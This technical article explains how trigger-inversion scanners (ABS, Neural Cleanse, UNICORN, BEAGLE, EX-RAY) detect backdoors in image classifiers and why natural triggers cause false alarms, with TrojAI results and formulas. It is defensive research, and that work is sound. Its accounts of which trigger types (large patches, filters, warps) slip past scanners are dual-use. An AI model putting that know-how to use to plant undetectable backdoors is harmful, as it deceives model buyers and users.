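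Natural triggers can be smaller than planted ones. Tao and colleagues found a patch that made a clean ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. It changed about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture. The planted patch in a backdoored ImageNet model they used for comparison was about 48 by 48 pixels, or 4.6%. Any size limit large enough to include the planted patch would also include the natural one.

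The difference can be small on CIFAR-10 too. In one model with a label-specific backdoor, Liu and colleagues found that the smallest patch had size 21 both for the pair of classes with the planted backdoor and for another pair without one. In a clean model, the smallest patch for any pair had size 24. A bound of 22 or 23 would separate these two models, but a defender would have no particular reason to choose it.

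Tao and colleagues report 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models, including some language models, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65 of them. The researchers' own detectors found more because they searched for more kinds of trigger, including ones that change with the image. With one such trigger, a clean model classified every cat picture they tested as a bird. Searching more widely is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself, since it will also find more natural triggers.

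Whether these findings are false positives depends on what the defender wants to know. Tao and colleagues argue that natural and planted backdoors are equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit both. A buyer checking whether a model is safe would want to know about either kind. But if the buyer is checking whether the supplier tampered with the model, a natural trigger is a false alarm, and TrojAI scored it that way.

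### Plain ABS on the TrojAI models

The TrojAI competition shows how often this happens across thousands of models. NIST, the US standards institute, published the model sets. Its *image-classification-aug2020* describes 1,104 training models for round 2, half of them with backdoors. Each model is over 99% accurate at classifying 5 to 25 kinds of invented traffic sign, shown against photographs of roads. The trigger is either a coloured polygon on the sign or one of five Instagram-style filters over the whole picture, and it affects one class, two classes or all of them. Competitors received 10 or 20 example images per class.

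Round 3 had 1,008 training models. According to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the design was the same except that it added adversarial training, which slightly alters some training images in whatever way most confuses the model, so that it learns to resist such changes. The largest permitted change was 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255. The organisers hoped that adversarial training would push the classes further apart and suppress natural triggers, which had caused most teams difficulty in round 2.

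*Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) announced subtler triggers for the fourth round. A model could have several triggers, and they could be set to work only under certain conditions. For example, a polygon might work only if it is red, or only in one part of the sign. NIST lists another 1,008 training models for this round, all adversarially trained. Competitors now had only two to five clean images per class.

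Liu and colleagues ran ABS on the training models from all three rounds. They set high limits on patch size so that ABS would miss few backdoors: 900 pixels in round 2, 1,600 in round 3 and 1,200 in round 4. These limits are three to five times K-Arm's, but only 2% to 3% of the picture. They don't apply to ABS's separate search for filters.

In round 2, ABS detected 254 of the 276 models with polygon backdoors. It also flagged 218 of the 552 clean models and classified the other 334 correctly. Its accuracy was therefore $(254 + 334)/828$, or 71%. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of calling every model clean.

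| Round and trigger | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Accuracy | Accuracy if every model is called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 (92%) | 218 of 552 (39%) | 71% | 67% |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 (94%) | 293 of 552 (53%) | 63% | 67% |
| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 (93%) | 208 of 504 (41%) | 70% | 67% |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 (85%) | 334 of 504 (66%) | 51% | 67% |
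| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 (96%) | 355 of 504 (70%) | 44% | 78% |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 (92%) | 376 of 504 (75%) | 53% | 58% |

(The accuracies here follow from the counts. For round 3 filters, Liu and colleagues print 53%.)

ABS caught most of the backdoors in every case, but it beat the trivial strategy only on polygons in rounds 2 and 3, and by just a few percentage points. It did worse on filters mainly because it flagged more clean models. An organisation using it this way on the round 4 models would have rejected at least 70% of the clean ones.

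A stricter bound would reduce these false positives but miss more backdoors. When Liu and colleagues raised the bound for ABS from 400 to 1,600 pixels, the true positive and false positive rates both rose in all three rounds. The trade-off remained after they added a second test to discard natural triggers. In round 2 with this test, raising the bound from 900 to 1,600 pixels caught 12 more backdoored models but also flagged 27 more clean ones.

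### A few images are easy to fool

ABS's polygon search flagged 41% of clean models in round 3 and 70% in round 4, even though the size bound was lower in round 4. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to the smaller number of clean images, which made it very easy to find bogus triggers that worked on all of them. The new kinds of trigger can't explain the increase, since clean models contain no planted triggers.

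Suppose a patch works on half of all the pictures in a class, which would make it a poor natural trigger and a poor backdoor. The chance that it works on every picture in a random sample depends heavily on the size of the sample:

| Clean images of the victim class | Chance that the patch works on all of them |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 |

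The problem is worse than this calculation suggests, because the search adjusts the patch to suit the same images it uses to evaluate it. With a patch of 1,200 pixels and two images, the search can adjust 3,600 colour values and has to change only two classifications. Testing the patch on held-out images, as ABS originally did, would help, but a defender with two images per class has very few to set aside.

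Raising the size bound also makes this worse, because a larger patch has more values to adjust. A defender looking for large triggers therefore needs more clean images than one looking for small patches.

### Are natural triggers weaker than planted ones?

If natural triggers usually had much lower success rates than planted ones, a scanner with enough images could reject them by requiring a high success rate. The TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues includes a study of whether they do. The study's researchers prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model.

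The researchers optimised patches to cause consistent misclassifications in both clean and backdoored traffic-sign models from round 11, a later round. The patches went through the same steps as the planted polygons, including simulated rain and fog. They tried three patch sizes, both on the sign and in the background, with five random starts for each model.

Large patches in the background had consistently high success rates because the models treated them as the main sign in the picture. Large patches on the sign also had high success rates, but the rates varied more. Small patches in the background usually worked less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign, which covered 5% to 15% of it, worked more often and were the closest match to the planted polygons.

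Some of the patches for backdoored models were rediscoveries of the planted trigger, so the researchers removed any patch that shared a victim or target class with a planted trigger. After this, clean and backdoored models gave similar results. None of the remaining small patches on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Optimised patches worked better than random noise, plain black patches or pictures of unfamiliar signs. The researchers concluded that natural vulnerabilities exist and could still be dangerous, but that they did not appear to distort the programme's scores.

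This is reasonable evidence that a scanner can use success rate to separate small planted patches from small natural ones on these models, but it doesn't show that the same would work elsewhere. Each attempt used a random victim class, while a scanner tries many pairs of classes and reports whichever looks most suspicious. The natural patch on the ImageNet model worked on almost 94% of images, well above the 80% limit in this study. The study also didn't include a search for natural filters or warps, and its large patches worked well on clean models, so it offers little help in searching for pervasive triggers.

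The researchers also looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best scanners had flagged as backdoored. They found only 2 out of 72 in round 2, 11 out of 144 in round 3 and 6 out of 144 in round 4. Plain ABS flagged far more of the training models, so most of its mistakes probably come from its own weaknesses, which better scanners could avoid.

In round 4, these difficult clean models tended to be those with the strongest adversarial training. This is surprising because the organisers had introduced adversarial training to suppress natural triggers. The researchers had not established that it caused the errors, and the scanners correctly classified many other models with strong adversarial training.

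### Scanners fail in opposite directions

Other scanners have also struggled with large triggers. Liu and colleagues tested Meta-Neural Analysis, TABOR, NeuronInspect and DeepInspect on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, 20 with composite backdoors and 20 with reflection backdoors. Meta-Neural Analysis trains a second classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. TABOR and NeuronInspect use techniques for explaining a model's answers. Those two and DeepInspect give each model an anomaly score based on the MAD, and Liu and colleagues chose the cut-off for each scanner that best separated clean models from backdoored ones.

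| Scanner | Composite backdoors caught | Clean models flagged in composite test | Reflection backdoors caught | Clean models flagged in reflection test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Neural Analysis | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| DeepInspect | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| NeuronInspect | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| TABOR | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

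When the triggers were reflections, TABOR passed almost every model and missed 18 of the 20 backdoors, while DeepInspect flagged every model, clean or backdoored. Their accuracies were still nearly the same, at 55% and 50%. The cut-offs were already the best available, so the scores of clean and backdoored models must have overlapped heavily, and moving the cut-offs would only have traded missed backdoors for false alarms.

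K-Arm missed most composite backdoors, catching 3 of 20 while wrongly flagging 1 of 20 clean models. With reflection triggers, it caught 18 of the backdoored models but also wrongly flagged 15 of the clean ones.

These tests are small, and Liu and colleagues ran them to compare other scanners with their own. Even so, the scan results would be of little use to a buyer. In the reflection test, TABOR passed 38 of the 40 models, and 18 of those 38 had a backdoor. For a buyer who initially thought a model had a 50% chance of being backdoored, a pass from TABOR would lower that chance only to 47%.

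## Can the scanner search for filters and warps instead of patches?

Trigger inversion can search for any image change that adjustable parameters can describe, so a defender who suspects a colour filter can search for one instead of a patch. The search needs a formula that can express the trigger and a limit on something other than trigger size, since a filter changes nearly every pixel.

### One kernel for the whole image

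ABS has a separate search for filters. Liu, Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with two Instagram filters: Nashville, which makes a picture yellowish and increases its contrast, and Gotham, which makes it black and white with a bluish tint. Instead of a mask and a pattern, the search adjusts a kernel, a small set of weights that the scanner applies in the same way at every position. In the simplest case, a pixel's new colour depends only on its old colour:

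$$x' = Wx + b$$

Here $x$ holds the red, green and blue values of one pixel, $W$ is a 3-by-3 table of weights, and $b$ holds three constants. The twelve numbers in $W$ and $b$ can describe sepia and high-contrast filters, which a mask and a pattern cannot. But a kernel cannot darken the corners more than the centre, or move pixels by different amounts in different places, as a warp does. Liu, Lee and colleagues claim only that ABS handles "simple" triggers of this type.

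ABS limits how much the kernel may change the picture by using structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look. For a small window of the original image $x$ and the same window of the changed image $x'$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Halving the contrast in a window without changing its average brightness gives about 0.8. Raising the average brightness from 100 to 150 without changing the contrast gives about 0.92. Below 0.7, the two images look quite different to a person.

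The lowest SSIM that the scanner allows has much the same role as the size bound in a patch search. The researchers who added a second test to ABS to discard natural triggers tried three values on the TrojAI filter models, with that test switched on:

| TrojAI round | Lowest SSIM allowed | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 145 of 276 | 4 of 552 | 83.7% |
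| 2 | 0.8 | 160 of 276 | 13 of 552 | 84.4% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 204 of 276 | 32 of 552 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 115 of 252 | 9 of 504 | 80.7% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 149 of 252 | 39 of 504 | 81.2% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 178 of 252 | 90 of 504 | 78.3% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 234 of 361 | 47 of 504 | 79.9% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 242 of 361 | 46 of 504 | 80.9% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 175 of 361 | 13 of 504 | 77.0% |

Accuracy varies by less than four percentage points within each round, and the researchers call the effect small. The errors change much more. In round 3, lowering the bound from 0.9 to 0.7 made the scanner catch 63 more backdoored models and flag 81 more clean ones. In round 4, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 reduced both numbers, which is hard to explain if a looser bound only lets in more kernels. The best bound was 0.7 in round 2 and 0.8 in the other two rounds, and a defender would not know which to use.

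How well the search works also depends on whether the trigger resembles a kernel. In tests by Cheng and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the filters that ABS recovered sent 97% of images to the target class when the planted trigger was the Gotham filter, 68% when it was the DFST style filter, and 21% when it was a warp.

### UNICORN: learning where the trigger is simple

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, try to avoid having a separate formula for each kind of trigger. They treat every trigger as a mask and a pattern, but not necessarily a mask and a pattern of pixels:

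$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big)$$

The function $\phi$ translates the image into another representation, where the pattern $t$ replaces part of it, and $\phi^{-1}$ translates the result back into pixels. For example, if $\phi$ describes each pixel by its brightness and tint instead of its red, green and blue values, replacing every tint with the same yellowish brown would produce a sepia picture. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, the formula becomes the one in Neural Cleanse.

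The defender does not know which representation suits the attacker's trigger, so the scanner, UNICORN, must find one. It uses two neural networks, $P$ in place of $\phi$ and $Q$ in place of $\phi^{-1}$, and adjusts their weights together with the mask and the pattern. (FeatureRE, an earlier method from the same group, also uses a network to generate the trigger.) Such networks can make almost any change to an image, so most of the design consists of restrictions on them.

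Translating a clean image with $P$ and back with $Q$ must return nearly the same image. The mask may cover at most 10% of the learned representation, and the triggered image must have an SSIM of at least 0.85 with the original. Without the SSIM limit, the search returned pictures whose subject was hard to make out.

The remaining restriction concerns the model's hidden layers. Suppose we run a triggered cat photograph and a clean ship photograph through the model as far as its last convolutional layer. We then keep a tenth of the activations from the cat photograph and take the rest from the ship. If that tenth contains the model's response to the trigger, the model should still answer "bird". With $h$ for the layers up to this point, $g$ for the remaining layers, $x_2$ for the ship photograph and $m'$ for the choice of activations, UNICORN requires that

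$$g\big(m'\odot h(\tilde{x}) + (1-m')\odot h(x_2)\big) = \text{bird}$$

Wang and colleagues tested this idea on a model with a known patch backdoor. After they replaced the other activations with ones from 100 random clean images, the model still predicted the target class 95% of the time. On one network design, removing the restriction lowered the average success rate of the inverted triggers from 94% to about 65%. But adding it to Neural Cleanse raised detection accuracy on a filter backdoor only from 52.5% to 55%, because Neural Cleanse still could not represent the filter.

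UNICORN's main evaluation covered eight attacks: a patch, a blended image, sinusoidal stripes, three Instagram filters, a warp, and a trigger that reduces the number of colour levels. UNICORN used ten clean images per class. Across 88 combinations of attack, dataset and network design, its inverted triggers worked on an average of 95.6% of new images. On one CIFAR-10 model with a warp backdoor, UNICORN's trigger worked on 99.95% of images, compared with 62% for Neural Cleanse's.

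A search this flexible might find working triggers equally well in clean models, so Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller detection test, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of three triggers. UNICORN flagged a model if the inverted trigger for any class worked on more than 90% of images.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse accuracy | K-Arm accuracy | UNICORN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
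| Colour filter | 52.5% | 50.0% | 97.5% |
| Warp | 67.5% | 72.5% | 92.5% |

UNICORN flagged only 1 of the 20 clean models, which is the best evidence that its restrictions work. But every model in this test had the same network design and classified CIFAR-10 images. In the larger evaluation, 5 of the 88 inverted triggers worked less than 90% of the time, including 2 of the 11 for warp backdoors, so the same rule would have missed those backdoors. UNICORN also took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

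### BEAGLE: learning from a captured attack

BEAGLE, Cheng and colleagues' method, starts from an attack that has already happened. Suppose the users of a model notice that it sometimes calls cats birds for no apparent reason. They send analysts the model, ten of the misclassified pictures and 100 clean images. The analysts want to build a scanner to find the same type of backdoor in other models, for which nobody has any triggered images.

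BEAGLE first separates each captured picture into a clean picture and a trigger. It knows neither, so it makes a rough guess at the trigger and then uses each part to improve the other. For triggers that replace or mix pixels, it solves the patch formula for the original image:

$$x = \frac{x' - m\odot p}{1-m}$$

For example, suppose a pixel has a brightness of 130 and is a blend of 70% original image and 30% reflected scene. If the reflected scene has a brightness of 200 at that pixel, the original brightness was $(130 - 0.3\times 200)/0.7 = 100$. Early guesses at the mask and pattern are poor, so the recovered image tends to be dark and noisy. BEAGLE adjusts the image's brightness and contrast to match the clean images, then reconstructs it with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that produces realistic pictures. It removes this reconstruction from the captured picture to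 get a better estimate of the trigger, and repeats the process.

The recovered clean picture and the trigger must meet four conditions. The model must assign the clean picture to the victim class, and to the target class once the trigger is added back. The trigger must also work on the 100 clean images, and the clean picture and trigger together must reproduce the captured picture.

Filters and warps need a different formula. BEAGLE calculates each new pixel value from the old pixel and its eight neighbours:

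$$x'_{i,j} = b_{i,j} + \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} w_{i,j}(p,q)\,x_{i+p,\,j+q}$$

Every position $(i,j)$ has its own 3-by-3 grid of weights $w$ and its own constant $b$, so the rule can vary across the picture. A grid with a weight of 1 on the right-hand neighbour and 0 everywhere else moves a pixel one place to the left. The Nashville filter uses the same grid at every position, and only the central weight is nonzero. This formula has no simple inverse, so BEAGLE relies on the GAN to recover the clean picture.

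On a CIFAR-10 image, the formula has 30,720 adjustable numbers, ten for each colour value. BEAGLE penalises differences between neighbouring grids to restrict the search. The formula handles red, green and blue separately, so it cannot turn a picture exactly black and white as Gotham does. Its approximation of Gotham still worked on 97% of CIFAR-10 test images, since a trigger only has to be close enough to activate the backdoor.

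BEAGLE tries both formulas and keeps the one whose trigger works better. Across the attacks in the study, the recovered triggers had an average success rate of 96%. For warps, the success rate fell from 90% with 100 clean images to 50% with 20 and 28% with ten. The number of captured pictures mattered much less, and two were enough to recover a warp that worked 94% of the time.

The second step is to summarise the attack. BEAGLE describes each recovered trigger with a list of numbers, such as the position, size and colours of a patch or the weights of a filter. It groups similar triggers, then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each number within each group.

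The last step builds a scanner for each group. BEAGLE takes an existing inversion scanner, such as Neural Cleanse or ABS, and replaces its penalty on size. If a property $f$ of the trigger had mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the group, the new penalty is

$$R(f) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |f-\mu| \le 1.04\,\sigma \\ \delta\,|f-\mu| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ sets its strength. For the TrojAI polygons, the mean size was about 1,317 pixels and the standard deviation about 284, so the scanner applied no penalty between roughly 1,030 and 1,600 pixels. Neural Cleanse always prefers a smaller patch, but this scanner penalises a patch of 300 pixels about as heavily as one of 2,300. It therefore steers the search away from many small natural triggers.

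### How much does knowing the attack help?

Cheng and colleagues compared BEAGLE's scanners with Neural Cleanse and both of ABS's searches, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each type of trigger. BEAGLE learned each attack from three other backdoored models. They also tried copying the triggers recovered from those three models onto clean images, and chose the best possible cut-off for this method.

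| Method | Universal patch | Label-specific patch | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS, patch search | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter search | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Copied triggers | 60% | 55% | 83% | 80% | 58% |
| BEAGLE scanners | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

For universal patches, BEAGLE classified only two more of the 40 models correctly than ABS's patch search did, so the difference could easily be chance. For label-specific patches, ABS was much better than Neural Cleanse because ABS searches pairs of classes, and BEAGLE was slightly better than ABS.

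ABS's filter search did well on Nashville, an Instagram filter that a linear kernel can imitate, and BEAGLE beat it by only one model. On Toaster, another Instagram filter, the same search did little better than guessing, and BEAGLE beat it by 11 models.

The result is clearest in the warp column, where BEAGLE reached 95% and none of the older searches exceeded 65%. In one ImageNet model, the planted warp made the classifier label images as tench, a kind of fish. The patch that Neural Cleanse found for this class was too large to distinguish from a natural trigger, and the filter that ABS found worked on only 20% of images.

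Copied triggers worked fairly well for filters but not for patches or warps, probably because an Instagram filter is the same in every model, while each attacker can choose a different patch or warping field.

The comparison is uneven, because BEAGLE had examples of every attack and the other scanners had none. Cheng and colleagues also tested a version of ABS that researchers had adjusted by hand using the organisers' description of TrojAI's polygon triggers. It was 90.5% accurate in round 2 and 91.0% in round 3, against 91.4% and 92.6% for BEAGLE with ABS. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing what to look for, whether from an announcement or from captured images. BEAGLE's contribution is to obtain and use that information automatically.

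The researchers then tested harder triggers on CIFAR-10, with 30 backdoored and 30 clean models for each trigger. The last two columns give the average success rate of the triggers that BEAGLE's scanners found. A scanner flagged a model if the trigger it found had a success rate of at least 88%.

| Planted trigger | ABS accuracy | BEAGLE accuracy | Success rate, backdoored models | Success rate, clean models |
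|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving patch | 83% | 100% | 100% | 19% |
| Reflection | 65% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 50% | 90% | 89% | 40% |
| Blended image | 85% | 93% | 93% | 54% |
| Invisible pattern | 52% | 95% | 95% | 74% |
| Warp | 58% | 93% | 94% | 80% |
| Style filter (DFST) | 58% | 92% | 96% | 79% |

BEAGLE was more accurate on every trigger, but its wider search also found changes that worked well on clean models. The average success rate on clean models was 80% with the warp scanner, compared with 20% for ordinary ABS. Cheng and colleagues explain that the neighbour formula is expressive enough for the search to find misleading changes unrelated to a backdoor. The scanner still flagged only 1 of the 30 clean models, but the average clean model was just over one standard deviation below the threshold, so a defender with other models or fewer clean images might well get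 more false alarms.

### What if nobody has seen the trigger before?

These methods all depend on some advance knowledge of the trigger. ABS can search for filters because its designers anticipated them, and BEAGLE needs captured images. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, but competitors knew which kinds of trigger to expect.

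A defender could run a separate search for every known kind of trigger and flag the model if any of them succeeds, which Cheng and colleagues describe as common practice. But the false alarms add up. If six searches each wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, and their errors were independent, together they would flag 26%. On the full TrojAI round 2 set, where BEAGLE had to handle both polygons and filters, it flagged only 8% of clean models and caught 467 of 552 backdoored ones. ABS with its published settings flagged 6% and caught 276. However, BEAGLE's samples included every kind of trigger in this test.

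Cheng and colleagues ran scanners built from patches and from filters on 20 models with warp backdoors and 20 clean ones. The patch scanner missed all 20 backdoors, and the filter scanner caught two. Their accuracies were 50% and 53%, compared with 93% for a scanner built from warps. The researchers acknowledge that BEAGLE will probably fail on attacks very different from those it was given, and leave this problem for future work.

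BEAGLE does better when the new trigger is a variation on a familiar one. When the researchers left one of TrojAI's five filters out of the samples, accuracy fell only from 93% to 87%. They also tested two attacks outside their main evaluation, composite triggers and LIRA, which uses a network to add faint changes to the picture. BEAGLE raised ABS's accuracy from 63% to 88% on composite triggers and from 60% to 98% on LIRA, but each time it had three models backdoored with the same attack to learn from. These results show that its two formulas can describe these triggers well enough, but not that it could detect them without examples.

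Cheng and colleagues compare their approach to the way security analysts study one software attack to protect other systems. This is reasonable if attackers reuse the same kinds of trigger, since one captured attack could help everyone who scans a model later. But the approach doesn't protect the first victims, and it requires somebody to notice the misclassifications, which may be difficult when the trigger is a warp that people can hardly see.

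UNICORN answers the objection better because it needs no captured images, and a single method detected patches, filters and warps. It still bounds the trigger's size, but in the learned representation, and its results depend on the bound. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the inverted triggers matched the planted ones inside the model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a filter backdoor, the score was 0.72 with the default bound of 10%, but 0.38 with a bound of 1% and 0.59 with a bound of 20%. The default was also the best of the five bounds they tried for the standard patch, the warp and the colour-reduction trigger. The main evaluation included all of these attacks, so its high success rates may partly reflect settings that happen to suit them. A stricter test would fix the settings first and then try UNICORN on a kind of trigger its designers had not considered.

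## How does symmetric feature differencing tell a planted trigger from a natural one?

The scanners described so far tell planted triggers from natural ones by size or success rate, and neither measure is reliable for large triggers. Liu and colleagues instead examine which features a trigger contains. They argue that a backdoor of any size makes the model choose the target class based on features that do not belong to that class. In their composite example, a butterfly in an image of a cat makes the model classify the image as a bird, even though a butterfly is not part of a bird.

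Natural triggers usually contain features of the target class, as the antler-like patch did. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, describes a 25-by-25-pixel patch that makes a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, a kind of songbird. A close-up of the patch shows shapes like a junco's eyes and beak.

This difference suggests a way to judge a trigger that ABS or another scanner has already found. The defender works out which internal features separate clean cats from clean birds, and then which features separate clean cats from the same cats with the trigger. The trigger is natural if it works through features that also separate cats from birds, and was probably planted if it works mostly through other features. Liu and colleagues call their procedure for finding the features that separate two sets of images symmetric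 feature differencing (SFD). The scanner add-on EX-RAY applies it to inverted triggers.

The comparison needs only pictures with and without the trigger, so it works the same way for a small patch, a butterfly that fills half the picture or a colour filter. The researchers' published code, PurduePAML's *Exray*, has one function for patches and another for filters. The upstream scanner still has to find a trigger first, with some limit on how much the trigger may change the image. But the limit can be much looser, because EX-RAY can discard many of the natural triggers that a loose limit lets in.

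### Exchanging features between two images

SFD compares two images by their feature maps in a hidden layer rather than by their pixels, because the same object part may appear in a different place in each image. A map that responds to beaks does so wherever the beak is, so SFD can exchange the evidence of a beak between two images by exchanging the whole map, without locating the beak.

SFD divides the model $F$ at a hidden layer into two parts, so that $F(x) = h(g(x))$. The first part, $g$, turns an image into $n$ feature maps, and the second part, $h$, turns these into a classification. Liu and colleagues choose a layer that represents features well, by default the second-to-last convolutional layer.

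Let $x_v$ be an image of the victim class $V$, such as a cat, and $x_t$ an image of the target class $T$, such as a bird. The feature mask $M$ has one entry for each feature map. An entry of 1 means that the two images exchange that map, and an entry of 0 means that each keeps its own. SFD looks for a mask that satisfies

$$h\big(g(x_v)\odot(1-M) + g(x_t)\odot M\big) = T$$

$$h\big(g(x_t)\odot(1-M) + g(x_v)\odot M\big) = V$$

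with as few nonzero entries as possible. In the upper equation, the cat receives the bird's maps wherever the mask is 1, and the model must now answer "bird". In the lower equation, the bird receives the cat's maps in the same places, and the model must answer "cat".

If the model classifies the two original images correctly, some mask always satisfies both equations, because exchanging every feature map also swaps the model's predictions. But exchanging everything doesn't show which features matter, so SFD requires the smallest mask that satisfies both equations.

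Liu and colleagues base their definition on a theory of causation that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. In their summary, an effect causally depends on a cause when the effect would occur if the cause did and would not occur if the cause did not. Here the cause is swapping certain features, and the effect is that the two classifications swap.

They illustrate this with a face-recognition model and two people who differ only in their noses, called Alex and Brian in Reese and colleagues' retelling. If we swap the noses in their pictures, the model classifies Alex as Brian and Brian as Alex. Swapping their mouths as well would have the same effect, but it isn't necessary, so only the nose counts as a distinguishing feature.

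The smallest mask is not always unique. Suppose Alex and Brian differ in their noses, eyes and mouths, and the model identifies a face as whichever person matches at least two of the three. The model's answers then swap only if at least two of these features are swapped. There are therefore three smallest masks, one for each pair of features, and each leaves out a feature that also distinguishes the two people.

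Lewis's theory has a similar difficulty with backup causes, which would have produced the effect if the actual cause had been absent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about how the theory treats such cases, known as preemption, led Lewis to revise it. For a scanner, this difficulty means that two masks may describe the same natural difference between two classes but share only some features.

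### Finding the mask

A layer with 512 feature maps has $2^{512}$ (about $10^{154}$) possible masks of zeros and ones, so a scanner cannot try them all. Liu and colleagues instead let each entry take any value from 0 to 1, which makes gradient-based optimisation possible. An entry between 0 and 1 mixes the two maps. For example, if a map has the value 10 for the cat and 2 for the bird, an entry of 0.25 gives the cat $0.75\times 10 + 0.25\times 2 = 8$ and the bird $0.75\times 2 + 0.25\times 10 = 4$.

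In the face example, a mask might have 1 for the nose, 0 for the eyes and 0.5 for the mouth. This means that exchanging the noses alone does not always change the answers, but exchanging the noses and mixing the mouths half and half does. The 2021 version calls a feature "must" if its entry is 1 and "may" if its entry is between 0 and 1.

For a pair of images, the optimiser minimises

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \operatorname{sum}(M) + w_V\,c_V + w_T\,c_T$$

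The first term is the sum of the mask's entries, which keeps the mask small. The cross-entropy $c_T$ is low when the cat with the bird's features gets a high probability of "bird", and $c_V$ is low when the bird with the cat's features gets a high probability of "cat". Each has a weight that switches between two values:

$$w = \begin{cases} w_{\text{large}} & \text{if } c > \alpha \\ w_{\text{small}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

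Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90%. If the classifier assigns only a 60% probability of "bird" to the cat with the bird's features, $c_T$ is about 0.51. This is above $\alpha$, so the weight on $c_T$ is large and the optimiser mainly raises that probability. Once the probability passes 90%, the weight drops and the optimiser can return to shrinking the mask.

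The search starts with every entry at 1, where the exchange is complete and the model should give the intended answers. The optimiser then reduces the entries. If it reduces one that the exchange depends on, the cross-entropy rises above $\alpha$, the large weight takes effect and the optimiser raises the entry again. Other entries can fall to 0. Liu and colleagues run this for 400 passes with Adam, a gradient-based optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.05.

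Defenders usually have several images of each class, and the mask should ideally work for every pair of a cat and a bird. With $m$ images of each, there are $m^2$ pairs. Liu and colleagues reduce this to $m$ by shuffling both sets and pairing them in order, so each image appears once. To compare clean cats with triggered ones, SFD instead pairs each photograph with its own triggered copy.

The shortcut saves time but makes the mask less reliable. A mask that works for ten pairs may fail for some of the other 90, and a different random order may produce a different mask. The risk should be greatest when the defender has only a few images, as in the fourth TrojAI round.

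### Why the exchange has to work in both directions

A simpler method would require only that copying the bird's features into the cat changes the classifier's answer to "bird". But that would find only one way to change the answer, and a natural trigger might use another, such as suppressing the cat's own features.

An invented model with two feature maps shows the problem. One map responds to whiskers and the other to beaks. The model's score for "cat" is the whisker value, and its score for "bird" is the beak value plus 2. The model chooses the class with the higher score.

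| Image | Whisker value | Beak value | Score for "cat" | Score for "bird" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Cat |
| Bird | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | Bird |
| Cat with the bird's beak map | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | Bird |
| Cat with the bird's whisker map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Bird |
| Bird with the cat's beak map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Bird |
| Bird with the cat's whisker map | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | Bird |
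| Bird with both of the cat's maps | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Cat |

Changing either map is enough to turn the cat into a bird, so a search in that direction alone might return a mask with only the beak. But changing only one map is not enough to turn the bird into a cat, so the two-way search has to return a mask with both.

Suppose that an upstream scanner finds a patch that hides the cat's whiskers. The triggered cat has 0 for both maps, and the model classifies it as a bird. It differs from the clean cat only in the whiskers. If the one-way search returns only the beak as the difference between cats and birds, the patch seems unrelated to that difference, and the scanner wrongly treats it as planted. The two-way mask includes the whiskers, so the scanner correctly treats the patch as natural.

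Liu and colleagues found a real case in a clean traffic-sign model from TrojAI's third round, for which ABS had inverted a natural trigger. When they required the exchange to work only from victim to target, the mask for the two classes and the mask for the trigger shared only one entry. They report that the two-way masks for this model overlapped much more, but they print only the one-way masks.

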